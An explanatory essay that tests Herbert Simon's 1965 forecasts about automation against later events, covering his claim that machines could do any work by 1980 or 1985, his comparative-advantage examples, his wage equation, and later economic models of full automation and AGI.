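# Herbert Simon's The Shape of Automation (1965): its forecasts about machines and work, checked against events

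## What Simon wrote, and what the famous sentence means in context

*The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) is a short book by the American economist and computer scientist Herbert A. Simon about what computers would do to jobs, wages and the running of companies. Most people who know of it know one sentence, in which Simon predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Far fewer quote his prediction that automation would raise wages without causing mass permanent unemployment. The two predictions need separate tests. The first is a *capability forecast*, a claim about what machines would be technically able to do, whatever the cost and whether or not anyone used them. The second is a *labor forecast*, covering wages, jobs, incomes and the mix of occupations.

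Simon (1916–2001) took his degrees in political science but won the highest honors in computing and economics. *Herbert A. Simon*, a profile from the scientific honor society Sigma Xi, lists the Turing Award in 1975 and the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 1978. By the time *The Shape of Automation* appeared in 1965, he and Allen Newell had created two of the earliest artificial intelligence programs, the Logic Theory Machine (1956) and the General Problem Solver (1957).

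### The book and its earlier versions

The 111-page book has an introduction on computers, followed by three parts. "The Long-Range Economic Effects of Automation" contains most of the argument about employment. "Will the Corporation Be Managed by Machines?" covers which jobs in a company computers will take over. "The New Science of Management Decision" covers how executives make decisions and how much of that work a program could do.

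Much of *The Shape of Automation* was already five years old when it appeared in 1965. Simon wrote the piece on the corporation for Anshen and Bach (1960), *Management and Corporations, 1985*, a symposium volume for the tenth anniversary of the business school at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. The essay looks twenty-five years ahead. The part on management decisions had been a separate 50-page book, *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), which Harper issued as the third volume of the Ford Distinguished Lectures. In 1977 Prentice-Hall published an enlarged, 175-page version of the 1965 book under the older title, *The New Science of Management Decision* (revised edition, 1977). Overlapping material has thus circulated under two titles and three dates, and an online reading guide, *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, lists the two titles as one book. The dates matter because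 a forecast with a deadline has to be checked against the year it was made.

### The alarm over automation

The 1965 book came out during a loud public argument about *technological unemployment*, or lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing workers. An essay in The American Interest begins its account in 1950, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener called the automatic machine the equivalent of slave labor and predicted unemployment that would make the 1930s look like a joke. The worry grew after the recession of 1958 because unemployment stayed high even though the economy recovered.

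Its best-known statement was a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. The committee had about 35 members, all academics, activists and writers, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The memorandum described three upheavals, in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", the committee's word for joining computers to self-regulating machines. Most of the text was about cybernation.

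The committee argued that cybernated production could turn out almost unlimited goods with less and less human labor, but that people got their incomes mainly through jobs. Workers replaced by machines would fall back on minimal welfare payments and buy little, so companies would produce less and lay off more workers. The committee proposed separating income from work by giving every individual and family an adequate income as a right.

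The committee reported that output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average, while the official unemployment rate had not dropped below 5.5 percent in the 1960s. It put the number of people who wanted work and had none at over eight million, twice the official count. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. These figures cover a few years of a weak recovery, so they are limited evidence of a permanent trend.

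A White House aide replied in April that Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. The committee already knew about the plan and had said in its letter that such tactics seemed bound to fall short. The commission reported in 1966, a year after Simon's book, and rejected the idea that an economic transformation was imminent: "We dissent from this view." According to The American Interest, the commission's survey of the 36 largest industries showed that automation was spreading much more slowly than the anecdotes suggested, and that sixteen of them were unlikely to see any in the following decade. The commissioners blamed unemployment on governments that had failed to keep demand growing.

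Simon was on the commission's side. He summed up his case in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, replying to a critical review by Robert Heilbroner, an economist who had signed the memorandum. Simon agreed that machines had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing, but argued that on balance they had not pushed them out of the labor market. After half a century of rapid technical progress, unemployment was below 4 percent. He concluded that "economic institutions, not technology" determine the level of employment, and complained that people were worrying about the "bogeyman of automation" when they should worry about population, poverty and nuclear weapons.

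Simon expected at least as much of machines as the alarmists did. The committee thought production would need progressively less labor, and Simon thought machines would soon be able to do every job there was. He disagreed with the committee about the consequences, and he explains why in the passage around the famous sentence.

### When the twenty years began

Writers who quote the sentence give it different dates. The American Interest dates it to 1956, which would make the deadline 1976. Many others cite the 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), who consulted the original sources of early AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization, dates it to 1960. The publishing history supports this date, since the 1965 book reissued work from 1960.

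The famous sentence probably comes from the lectures rather than the symposium essay, though the evidence is not conclusive and both 1960 texts deal with computers, managers and comparative advantage. Muehlhauser's entry for "Simon (1960)" leads to a record of *The New Science of Management Decision*. Just before the famous sentence, Simon tells his audience that he does "not have time" to report his analysis in detail, which fits a lecture. The symposium essay does go into that analysis. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), by the economist Richard Langlois, quotes the essay at length, including worked examples on page 25 and a list of human strengths on page 31. The lecture passage also looks twenty years ahead, while the essay looks twenty-five.

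The choice of text doesn't affect whether the forecast counts as right or wrong. The sentence was in print by 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980. Counting from the 1965 book, because Simon was still willing to publish the sentence then, gives 1985, which is also the year he was looking ahead to in the essay.

### The passage, step by step

In the passage, which Muehlhauser reproduces in full, Simon says that work will be divided according to comparative advantage. Machines will take over the tasks in which their productivity exceeds people's by the widest relative margin, and people will keep those in which the margin is narrowest. From "some armchair analysis" of what this implies for occupations in twenty years, he concludes that machines will be technologically capable of any work, but that economically people will keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible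 handling of rough surroundings. His examples are some manual work, operating machines such as earth-movers, some problem solving that has no set procedure, and face-to-face services. He expects people to do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and somewhat more of the upkeep of the system that does it.

The argument here depends on a distinction from the theory of trade. A producer has an *absolute advantage* at a task if it is more productive at that task than another producer. It has a *comparative advantage* at a task if its productivity relative to the other producer's is higher there than at other tasks. A producer that is worse at everything can still have a comparative advantage at the task where it is least far behind.

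Simon illustrated this with office work, in a passage Langlois quotes from the 1960 essay. He supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Although the computer would have the absolute advantage in both tasks, Simon expected the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees to fall and the number of stenographers to rise.

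To see why, suppose a company's daily bookkeeping would take people 1,000 hours, its daily stenography would take them another 1,000, and it can afford one hour of computer time. These numbers are invented.

| Use of the computer hour | Hours of bookkeeping left for people | Hours of stenography left for people | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Dictation | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
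| Arithmetic | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An hour of computing saves 1,000 hours of labor if it goes to arithmetic and 100 if it goes to dictation, so the company gives the computer the arithmetic. The staff, which had been half bookkeepers and half stenographers, becomes all stenographers. For the computer to do what a person does in an hour of dictation, the company would have to give up ten hours' worth of human work in arithmetic, whereas a person who could do either job would give up only one.

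The example has two limits. Simon's claim is about shares. The company employs exactly as many stenographers as before, and 1,000 hours of bookkeeping work are gone. The example doesn't show whether those bookkeepers find other jobs, or at what pay, which is a question for the labor forecast. The result also depends on computer time being scarce. With eleven hours of it a day, the company could give the computer the dictation as well and employ nobody in either job.

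Simon adds a parallel case about executives. If computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions and only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with decisions of equal quality, then computers will make the investments and executives will handle the grievances. The division depends on the ratio between the two speed advantages, which is ten to one as in the office example, and not on the prestige of the work. Executives therefore lose the task that most people would have thought harder.

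### Whether the sentence is about human-level AI

Muehlhauser writes that, in context, "it isn't so clear" that Simon had in mind human-level machine intelligence or something like it, because Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage over machines in many areas. This is a useful corrective to those who quote the sentence without the half of the passage in which people go on working, but it fails as an argument about what machines would be able to do.

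If a machine is *a* times as productive as a person at one task and *b* times as productive at another, and *a* is larger than *b*, the person has the comparative advantage in the second task. This is true whether *a* is 1,000 and *b* is 100, or *a* is a million and *b* is 100,000. It is also true when *b* is one half, meaning the machine is worse than the person at the second task. The person has no comparative advantage in either task only if *a* and *b* are exactly equal. So the statement that people will keep a comparative advantage somewhere is true at practically every level of machine ability, and a reader can't infer from it which level Simon expected.

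Simon's examples are a better guide to what he thought machines could do. In them, the computer outperforms the stenographer a hundredfold, and it settles grievances ten times faster than the executive and just as well. The figures are hypothetical, but they would be an odd choice if he believed that machines would remain unable to deal with people.

Summaries of Simon often lose this point. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, cites page 6 of the 1965 book for the principle that people and machines can both be fully employed "regardless of their relative productivity", which fits the passage. But the entry ends with people doing tasks "which can only be done by people", which is a claim about absolute advantage. There are no such tasks if machines can do any work.

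The 1960 essay is more explicit than the lectures. Simon wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected a tested theory of human thinking, including its interaction with emotions and values, within the same period. Langlois quotes two further lines that rank abilities by how soon machines would have them. Simon thought duplicating the brain's problem solving was "not far off" and would be surprised if it took more than a decade, but duplicating the eyes, hands and legs was much further away. This explains why rough terrain and manual work appear among the jobs he left to people. The forecast still covers those jobs, because "any and all" functions include them.

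Some of Muehlhauser's other evidence also weakens his reading. In a 1957 talk, Simon said that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser himself interprets that remark as optimism about highly general AI within a few decades. In 1961, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within a lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

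Langlois correctly separates Simon's sweeping claim about what machines could do from his economic claim about what people would use them for. Simon wrote that building machines that think and decide "says nothing of how we shall use them".

Muehlhauser's doubt is partly justified, because Simon wrote of machines, in the plural, and of work. He did not say that any single machine would have the whole range of a human mind. A thousand special-purpose machines, each built at ruinous expense for one occupation, would fulfill the forecast without anything a researcher today would call human-level AI. Langlois expects economic pressure to favor such narrow machines, which he calls "idiots-savants", however far the technology advances. The forecast is therefore less strict than its reputation, since it allows abilities to be divided among machines, but together they must still cover every kind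 of work people can do. A single kind of work that people could do in 1980, or in 1985 on the generous count, and that no machine could do at any price would make it false.

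## How the forecast of machine ability turned out

Machines could not do "any work that a man can do" in 1980 or 1985, and evidence from late 2026 doesn't show that they can now. Simon also made several narrower claims about machines, some of which were more accurate. The table lists the main narrower claims, along with the best known of four ten-year predictions from a lecture he gave in November 1957.

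| Claim | Deadline | Machines at the deadline | Machines in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do any work a person can do | 1980, or 1985 on the generous count | No. Noticing people in a room was at or beyond the limit of robotics | Not shown, least of all for physical work |
| Machines can perform every human function in an organization | Well before 1985 | No. Expert systems did a few specialized jobs | Not shown |
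| Machines duplicate the brain's problem solving | 1970 | No | Yes in much of mathematics and software; not shown for all desk work |
| Eyes, hands and legs are much harder to replace than the brain | None given | True in 1983, by Simon's own account | Mostly true, with driving as a partial exception |
| A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | No | Yes, since 1997 |

### The program behind the forecast

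Simon was confident because he had a working program, the Logic Theorist, which he wrote with Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The program worked backward from the statement to prove. If it could turn an axiom or an already proven theorem into that statement by substituting for its variables, the proof was complete. Otherwise it looked for a known theorem of the form "if A, then B" in which B matched the statement, and tried to prove A instead. Each step could be followed by several others, so the number of possible paths grew exponentially. The program used rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, to drop paths that looked unpromising. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, and one of its proofs was shorter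 than Whitehead and Russell's.

The General Problem Solver followed a year or two later and could work on problems outside logic. Simon explained it in a June 1994 interview with the science magazine Omni, using the example of a trip to the airport. The program compares the current location with the destination, finds a difference of 20 miles, and searches its memory for something that reduces distance, such as a taxi. Getting a taxi then becomes the next problem, which a telephone call solves.

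Both programs rearranged symbols, and Simon believed that thinking consists of doing so. He told a business audience that a machine that can process symbols has "the ability, with appropriate programming, to think" (reported by Staples, 1983, in *Computer Intelligence*). He also thought the underlying processes were simple. He told Omni that an ant's path across a beach looks complicated only because the ant has to go around obstacles on its way home. On this view, experts and beginners have the same mental machinery but differ in what they know, so a program that can search selectively and recognize familiar patterns lacks only an expert's knowledge.

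In his 1957 lecture, excerpted at length on the blog Conversable Economist, Simon granted that computers had so far helped mainly with well-structured problems, which a person can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are different. Drafting a sick-leave policy requires choosing words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon said researchers had begun to learn how to program computers for these problems too, but warned that successful examples were "still very few". He should have given this warning more weight. The Logic Theorist received its problems already written in symbols, with exact rules for changing them, so its success was poor evidence about problems that have neither.

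### What Shannon and Dreyfus doubted

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the difficulty in a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes. Shannon said that a computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly, but nobody could describe the brain that precisely. Long calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually hard. He suspected that such work needed a different type of computer, whose parts had no simple individual functions and produced results only as a group. In 1963 he wrote that first-rate translation would require a program to have some notion of what the text meant. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two, since the largest had a few thousand cells and the brain, by his estimate, had ten billion.

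In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research institute RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded quickly at first and then stalled. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. The Logic Theorist also looked less impressive by then, because a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics.

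Dreyfus explained the stall with the example of betting on horses. A program can weigh each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do so better than an average gambler. But the result may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter never finishes, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the decisive one. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention and notice when one becomes relevant, and Dreyfus saw no way to write that ability down as instructions. He expected computers to do well where rules are explicit and possibilities few, as in checkers or simple logic, to struggle with chess, and to fail at everyday language and ill-defined problems. Most jobs involve some everyday language or ill-defined problems, so if he was right, Simon's forecast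 could not come true.

Dreyfus was right about the timing, but he went too far when he called informal activity "totally intractable" for digital computers. By 2026, language models running on digital computers could hold conversations, translate and write software. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably, as referring to digital computers programmed with the methods of the day, and thinks his criticisms of those methods were largely correct. Current models are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules of thumb written by a programmer. They are close to what Shannon asked for, though they run on digital chips. Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace this approach to a school that competed with Simon's. That school modeled intelligence on learning and used statistics, while Simon's modeled it on problem solving and used logic.

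The early researchers also had very little computing power, and some underestimated how much they would need. In the 1961 discussion, Minsky said he doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

### Machines in 1970, 1980 and 1985

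Simon's deadline for duplicating the brain's problem solving was 1970. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near artificial intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50.

By the early 1980s the commercial successes were *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to one narrow kind of decision. R1 configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. In the talk that Staples reported, Simon praised Caduceus, a program for internal medicine that he thought doctors should consult on difficult cases, and other programs that worked out how to manufacture organic molecules. His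 forecast could have been met by a separate machine for each occupation, so it failed because many occupations had no such machine, not because these programs were narrow.

Simon himself named one of those occupations in the same talk, which he gave in 1983, between the stricter deadline of 1980 and the more generous one of 1985. He said experience had shown that college professors and businessmen were much easier to automate than bulldozer operators. Looking around a room and seeing people in it was still at or beyond the frontier of robotics, he said, and robots needed stronger, lighter hands to pick up eggs without breaking them. He advised anyone worried about large numbers of robots not to expect them soon.

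Simon described the obstacles to a robot bulldozer operator as "very fundamental problems of applied research", which means that engineers lacked the knowledge as well as the money to build one. The forecast therefore fails even if it is read as ignoring cost. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) welcomed a drastic reduction of human toil but still placed it in the future. The claim about organizations fails on the same evidence, because organizations also employ people to drive, clean and repair things.

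### Simon's verdict on his own predictions

According to Langlois, Simon said in 1994 that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. The Omni interview supports a narrower claim. When the interviewer brought up AI researchers' rosy predictions, Simon listed and defended his four from 1957, on chess, mathematics, music and psychology. He did not mention the sentence about "any work", so the interview is not evidence that he thought it had come true.

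The forecast was clearly wrong about chess. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves, and Dreyfus found no program in 1965 that could play even amateur chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Simon had told Omni in 1994 that the job would take 40 years instead of 10, which was exactly right. He blamed the delay on a lack of effort, since he had expected far more people to work on computer chess. That may explain the delay in chess, but machine translation stalled even though it was well funded.

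Deep Blue also won with a method that drew little on Simon's account of human thought. He believed that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, while the best chess computer of 1994 could look at 50 million positions before a move. The machines did search selectively, and Simon and Seirawan (1997) estimated that Deep Blue effectively followed up four or five options at each move. But speed took the place of much of the judgment that Simon had hoped to program.

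Simon's evidence for his music prediction is weaker than he made it sound. He had played records of two computer compositions from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians without identifying them, and the musicians found them aesthetically interesting. But he had predicted that critics would accept such music as having "considerable aesthetic value". In the 1957 lecture, he had already cited a competent judge who found music from the same university's computer "aesthetically interesting", so the musicians' similar response is not much evidence that the prediction came true.

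Simon had predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1994 he recalled predicting that a computer would prove a significant theorem, and he gave no example. One early candidate was a computer's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised as something the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that the proof was usually credited to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

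The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Simon conceded that people could quibble about "most". He told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he regarded programs that simulate thinking as psychological theories, not metaphors. Even by that generous standard, acceptance of the General Problem Solver and some other programs falls well short of most of psychology. None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967, but in a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

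### Machines in late 2026

The claim about problem solving looks much better now. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but the result is still far beyond what Simon's 1957 prediction about theorems required.

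Software shows similar progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the figure at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which many jobs lack. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for saying a machine can do a job.

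People still do part of the work even at companies that build these models. By October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). This is indirect evidence about capability, because it describes how one company works and not what its models could do alone.

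*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported when a panel expected AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) said 2047. Simon's claim is easier to satisfy, since a machine can do a job without outperforming nine in ten of the people who hold it. The panel also answered in April and May, before the Riemann proof. Still, it probably would not have given dates more than twenty years away if it thought machines could already do nearly all desk work.

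None of this evidence covers physical work, and "any work" includes rewiring an old house and lifting a patient out of bed. The best-known advance outside the office is in driving. In 2002 Langlois listed truck driving among the jobs that suit people, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Those cars have to detect people, which Simon considered a frontier problem in 1983. But a road is a prepared surface with markings and rules, and a taxi never has to pick anything up. Success at mathematics, software and driving doesn't show that machines can do manual work in unprepared places. Until someone demonstrates that across the manual trades, the forecast remains unfulfilled, more than forty years after its later deadline.

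### Whether thinking came before movement

Simon's ranking, with the brain easier to replace than the eyes, hands and legs, has held up better than his dates. He also explained it well. In a passage from the 1960 essay that Langlois quotes, Simon wrote that designers can make a machine work in a complicated world either by making it adaptable or by simplifying its surroundings. Langlois illustrates this with the American West, where explorers crossed rough country on foot and railroad companies later laid track for locomotives, which could not cross it otherwise. A theorem reaches a computer in symbols, which the machine can already handle. A construction site or a sickroom has not been simplified for a machine, and simplifying it may cost more than hiring a person.

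Langlois adds that people underestimate how much computation seeing, grasping and walking need because these abilities evolved over a very long time, which makes a task like taking an egg out of a refrigerator feel easy. He also mentions a task that doesn't fit Simon's ranking. Deciding what to make for a midnight snack takes almost no physical skill, but it was a daunting problem for a computer because so many facts might be relevant and nearly all of them turn out not to be.

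For the years up to 1985, the division that Shannon and Dreyfus drew fits events better than Simon's. Machines handled logic and some medical diagnosis early, while translation, which requires no manual work, stayed poor. Simon expected machines to be capable of all kinds of thinking within a decade, but only thinking with explicit rules was that close. His remark about professors and bulldozer operators overrated the machines of 1983 for the same reason. Caduceus could match a specialist at one part of the job, but no program could teach a seminar or judge whether a student's idea was worth pursuing.

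## Why Simon expected wages to rise, and when the argument fails

Simon based his optimism about wages on two arguments, neither of which depended on his dates for what machines would be able to do. The first was comparative advantage, which implies that everyone can find work at some wage. If a machine does a job for $5 an hour, a person can still get the job by accepting less. But Simon conceded in 1977 that comparative advantage doesn't determine the wage or even keep it above subsistence. To predict rising wages, he needed the second argument, a small model of the economy in the 1965 book.

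### The wage equation

The model has a single good, which people can either consume or save and use as capital. Grain is a helpful picture, because a farmer can eat it or sow it. Producing one unit of the good takes *a* units of labor and *b* units of capital, the *labor coefficient* and the *capital coefficient*. A producer pays a wage *w* for each unit of labor. Each unit of capital costs 1 + *r*, where the 1 replaces the capital that production uses up and *r* is the interest rate. The good has a price of 1, and competition drives costs up to that price:

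*w* · *a* + (1 + *r*) · *b* = 1

Labor gets whatever doesn't go to capital, so *w* = [1 − (1 + *r*) · *b*] / *a*. The wage is in units of the good, so it is a *real wage*, a measure of what workers can buy. The table applies the equation to some hypothetical methods of production.

| Method | *a* | *b* | *r* | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.12 |
| Less labor | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.40 |
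| Less capital | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10% | 1.34 |
| Far less labor, more capital | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10% | 1.70 |
| Far less labor, more capital | 0.2 | 0.6 | 35% | 0.95 |
| Old method | 0.5 | 0.4 | 35% | 0.92 |

In Simon's argument, wages rise even when production needs less labor. At the old wage of 1.12, a unit made by the method in the second row costs about 0.89 and sells for 1. Producers try to expand, but the number of workers is fixed, so they bid the wage up to 1.40, where the extra profit is gone. The wage also rises when a method saves capital. Firms adopt a new method only if it lowers their costs, and if the interest rate doesn't change, only a higher wage can remove the extra profit. Simon concluded that at a constant interest rate, technical progress "can only produce a rising level of real wages".

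Simon saw one case in which the argument fails, when a method saves labor by using more capital and so makes capital scarce and pushes interest rates up sharply. In the table, the method with far less labor allows a wage of 1.70 at an interest rate of 10 percent but only 0.95 at 35 percent. Firms would not go back to the old method, because at 35 percent it allows a wage of only 0.92. Workers would therefore earn less than the 1.12 they started with.

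In this example, workers lose only if the interest rate passes 29 percent, because the new method is such a large improvement. With a weaker invention, a smaller rise is enough. If *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.59, the wage is 1.17 at 10 percent interest, slightly better than before. At 13 percent it is 1.11, which leaves workers worse off than before, even though the old method would pay only 1.10 at that rate.

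Simon expected the return on capital to stay steady because people adjust how much they save. If capital earns more than people require for postponing consumption, they save more, capital becomes plentiful and its return falls back. If it earns less, they save less and the return recovers. Capital in the model is output that nobody has consumed, so its supply can keep growing. The supply of labor is fixed, so in the long run the gains go to labor.

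### Whether capital stays cheap

More than fifty years later, Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, reached the same result without knowing of Simon's and extended it to an economy with many goods and many kinds of workers. Their working version, *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), assumes a constant interest rate, competitive markets, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Under these assumptions, new technology must raise the real wage of at least one kind of worker. It also raises the average wage if investment goods such as machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, a condition that most price data support. If workers can move freely between occupations, all of them gain.

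The result concerns only averages, so most workers could still lose, and employers could have no use for some kinds of labor even at a wage of zero. Caselli and Manning also consider a rise in the interest rate. In an economy with one good and one kind of worker, total wages change by the extra output that the technology gets from existing inputs, minus the stock of capital times the rise in the interest rate. Workers lose if the second amount is larger. Caselli and Manning treat this case as hypothetical because the interest rate depends on how patient people are, and they see no reason for technology to change that.

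Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, supply a reason that has nothing to do with patience. Families lose their fortunes, through bad luck or through heirs who spend them, so an economy has to offer a higher return to keep a larger stock of capital in existence. In their basic model the interest rate is

*r* = ρ + *p* · σ · α

where ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, *p* is how often fortunes disappear, σ measures how reluctant people are to shift consumption over time, and α is capital's share of net income. Automation raises α and therefore raises *r* permanently. Part of the gain goes to people who already own wealth, and wages can stagnate or fall. If fortunes never disappeared, *p* would be zero and *r* would always equal ρ, as Simon assumed.

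Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on wealth in the United States has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though the interest rate on government bonds fell. This rise is far too small to cancel the gains from a major invention like the one in the table, but it could cancel the gains from a weak one. The estimates don't show that automation caused the whole rise, since other economists have blamed growing market power and a rising premium on safe assets.

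*The Labour Market Impact*, a set of slides on the Caselli and Manning paper presented at the Bank of England in 2018, accepts that wages could fall if the supply of capital is limited. The problem would then be too little investment, not too much as people who fear robots usually suppose, so more saving would help. Acemoglu (2024) argues in *Capital and Wages* that more capital can instead lower wages by prompting firms to automate more.

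### Machines that need no workers

In all of these arguments, production still needs some labor. Simon's equation can also describe *full automation*, in which machines produce everything without human labor, although this extension is not his. Suppose a new method has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5. Half a unit of capital now yields a whole unit of output, so capital doubles in each period. The equation becomes (1 + *r*) · 0.5 = 1, so *r* is 1.0, or 100 percent.

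Employers can keep using the old method, but nobody will lend to them for less than the machines return. The 0.4 units of capital that the old method needs now cost 0.8. That leaves 0.2 to pay for half a unit of labor, so the wage drops from 1.12 to 0.40.

More saving can't reverse the fall in wages. In an ordinary economy, the return on additional capital eventually declines because there are too few workers to operate it. When machines need no workers, the thousandth earns as much as the first. Full automation therefore removes the mechanism that was supposed to keep the interest rate steady. Everyone can still find work at a wage of 0.40, as comparative advantage implies, but that may not be enough to live on. If the machines improved until *b* was 0.4, the wage would be zero.

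Inventors could prevent this by improving the tools that people use as well as the machines that replace them. If the old method came to need only 0.15 units of capital instead of 0.4, it would pay 1.40 even with interest at 100 percent. The machines could also be too expensive for this to happen. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.95, a unit of output would cost 1.045 at the original interest rate, and no firm would make it that way. Simon's two forecasts are consistent in that case, because the capability forecast ignores cost. But if machines that can do any work also become cheap, the capability forecast undermines his forecast of rising wages.

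### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. An essay, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, notes that horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war in 1910, after decades of radical technical progress. By 1960 engines had made them obsolete, and the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85 percent. The fact that workers are still needed after many earlier machines is therefore weak evidence that they will be needed after the next ones.

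Simon had already considered horses in the 1965 book. He pointed out that the supply of horses followed demand, because owners bred fewer when there was less work for them. The supply of people doesn't depend on the labor market in that way. In terms of his model, horses resembled capital. Their numbers adjusted until a horse's work just covered the expense of keeping it, so horses could never benefit from progress as a fixed number of workers could.

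That explains well why horses disappeared, but it is less reassuring about pay, because wages have to fall if the number of workers can't. According to a passage quoted in *Machines Replacing Humans*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept working, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed". The post replies that people can learn to work with new machines, whereas horses could not learn to drive tractors, but this reply is no longer convincing once machines drive the tractors too.

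Caselli and Manning accept a version of the same point. If firms could build robots identical or superior to people, labor would no longer be a fixed input, and wages would fall to zero in the long run. They still assume a constant interest rate, so production has no limit and the prices of all goods also fall to zero. They call this total abundance, and concede that their method can't describe how an economy would reach it because it compares only settled states.

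### Who owns the machines

Even if total income rises, the gains could go to the people who own the machines. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at SRI International, made this case in his 1984 article on employment and income. He replied to readers' objections in *AI's Impact on Employment*, an exchange of letters in AI Magazine. He said the problems were how to distribute income and make good use of time, not unemployment itself. He thought factory workers would vote for automation if it came with an income that didn't depend on having a job. Joop Schopman of the University of Utrecht, one of the letter writers, doubted that owners of fully automated factories would pay for this income and expected them to leave for countries with lower taxes.

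In the full-automation example, the effect on a worker depends on how much capital the worker owns. Under the old method, each unit of labor works with 0.8 units of capital. A worker who owned that much would lose 0.72 in wages when the machines arrived and gain the same amount in interest. A worker who owned nothing would lose the same wages and gain no interest. As capital accumulated, the owners would become much richer.

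Ownership also limits a remedy that Caselli and Manning propose. A government could tax workers who gain from technology to compensate those who lose, without taxing robots. Under full automation there may be no workers who gain, in which case the money would have to come from the owners of capital.

### Wages in models of advanced AI

Language models have revived interest in full automation among economists, who usually discuss it as *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can perform every task a person can. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing they require. Machines take over the tasks that require the least computing first. Production needs every task, so as long as enough tasks remain beyond machines, workers are a bottleneck and wages stay high. Each advance in automation pushes wages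 up by raising output, but also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks.

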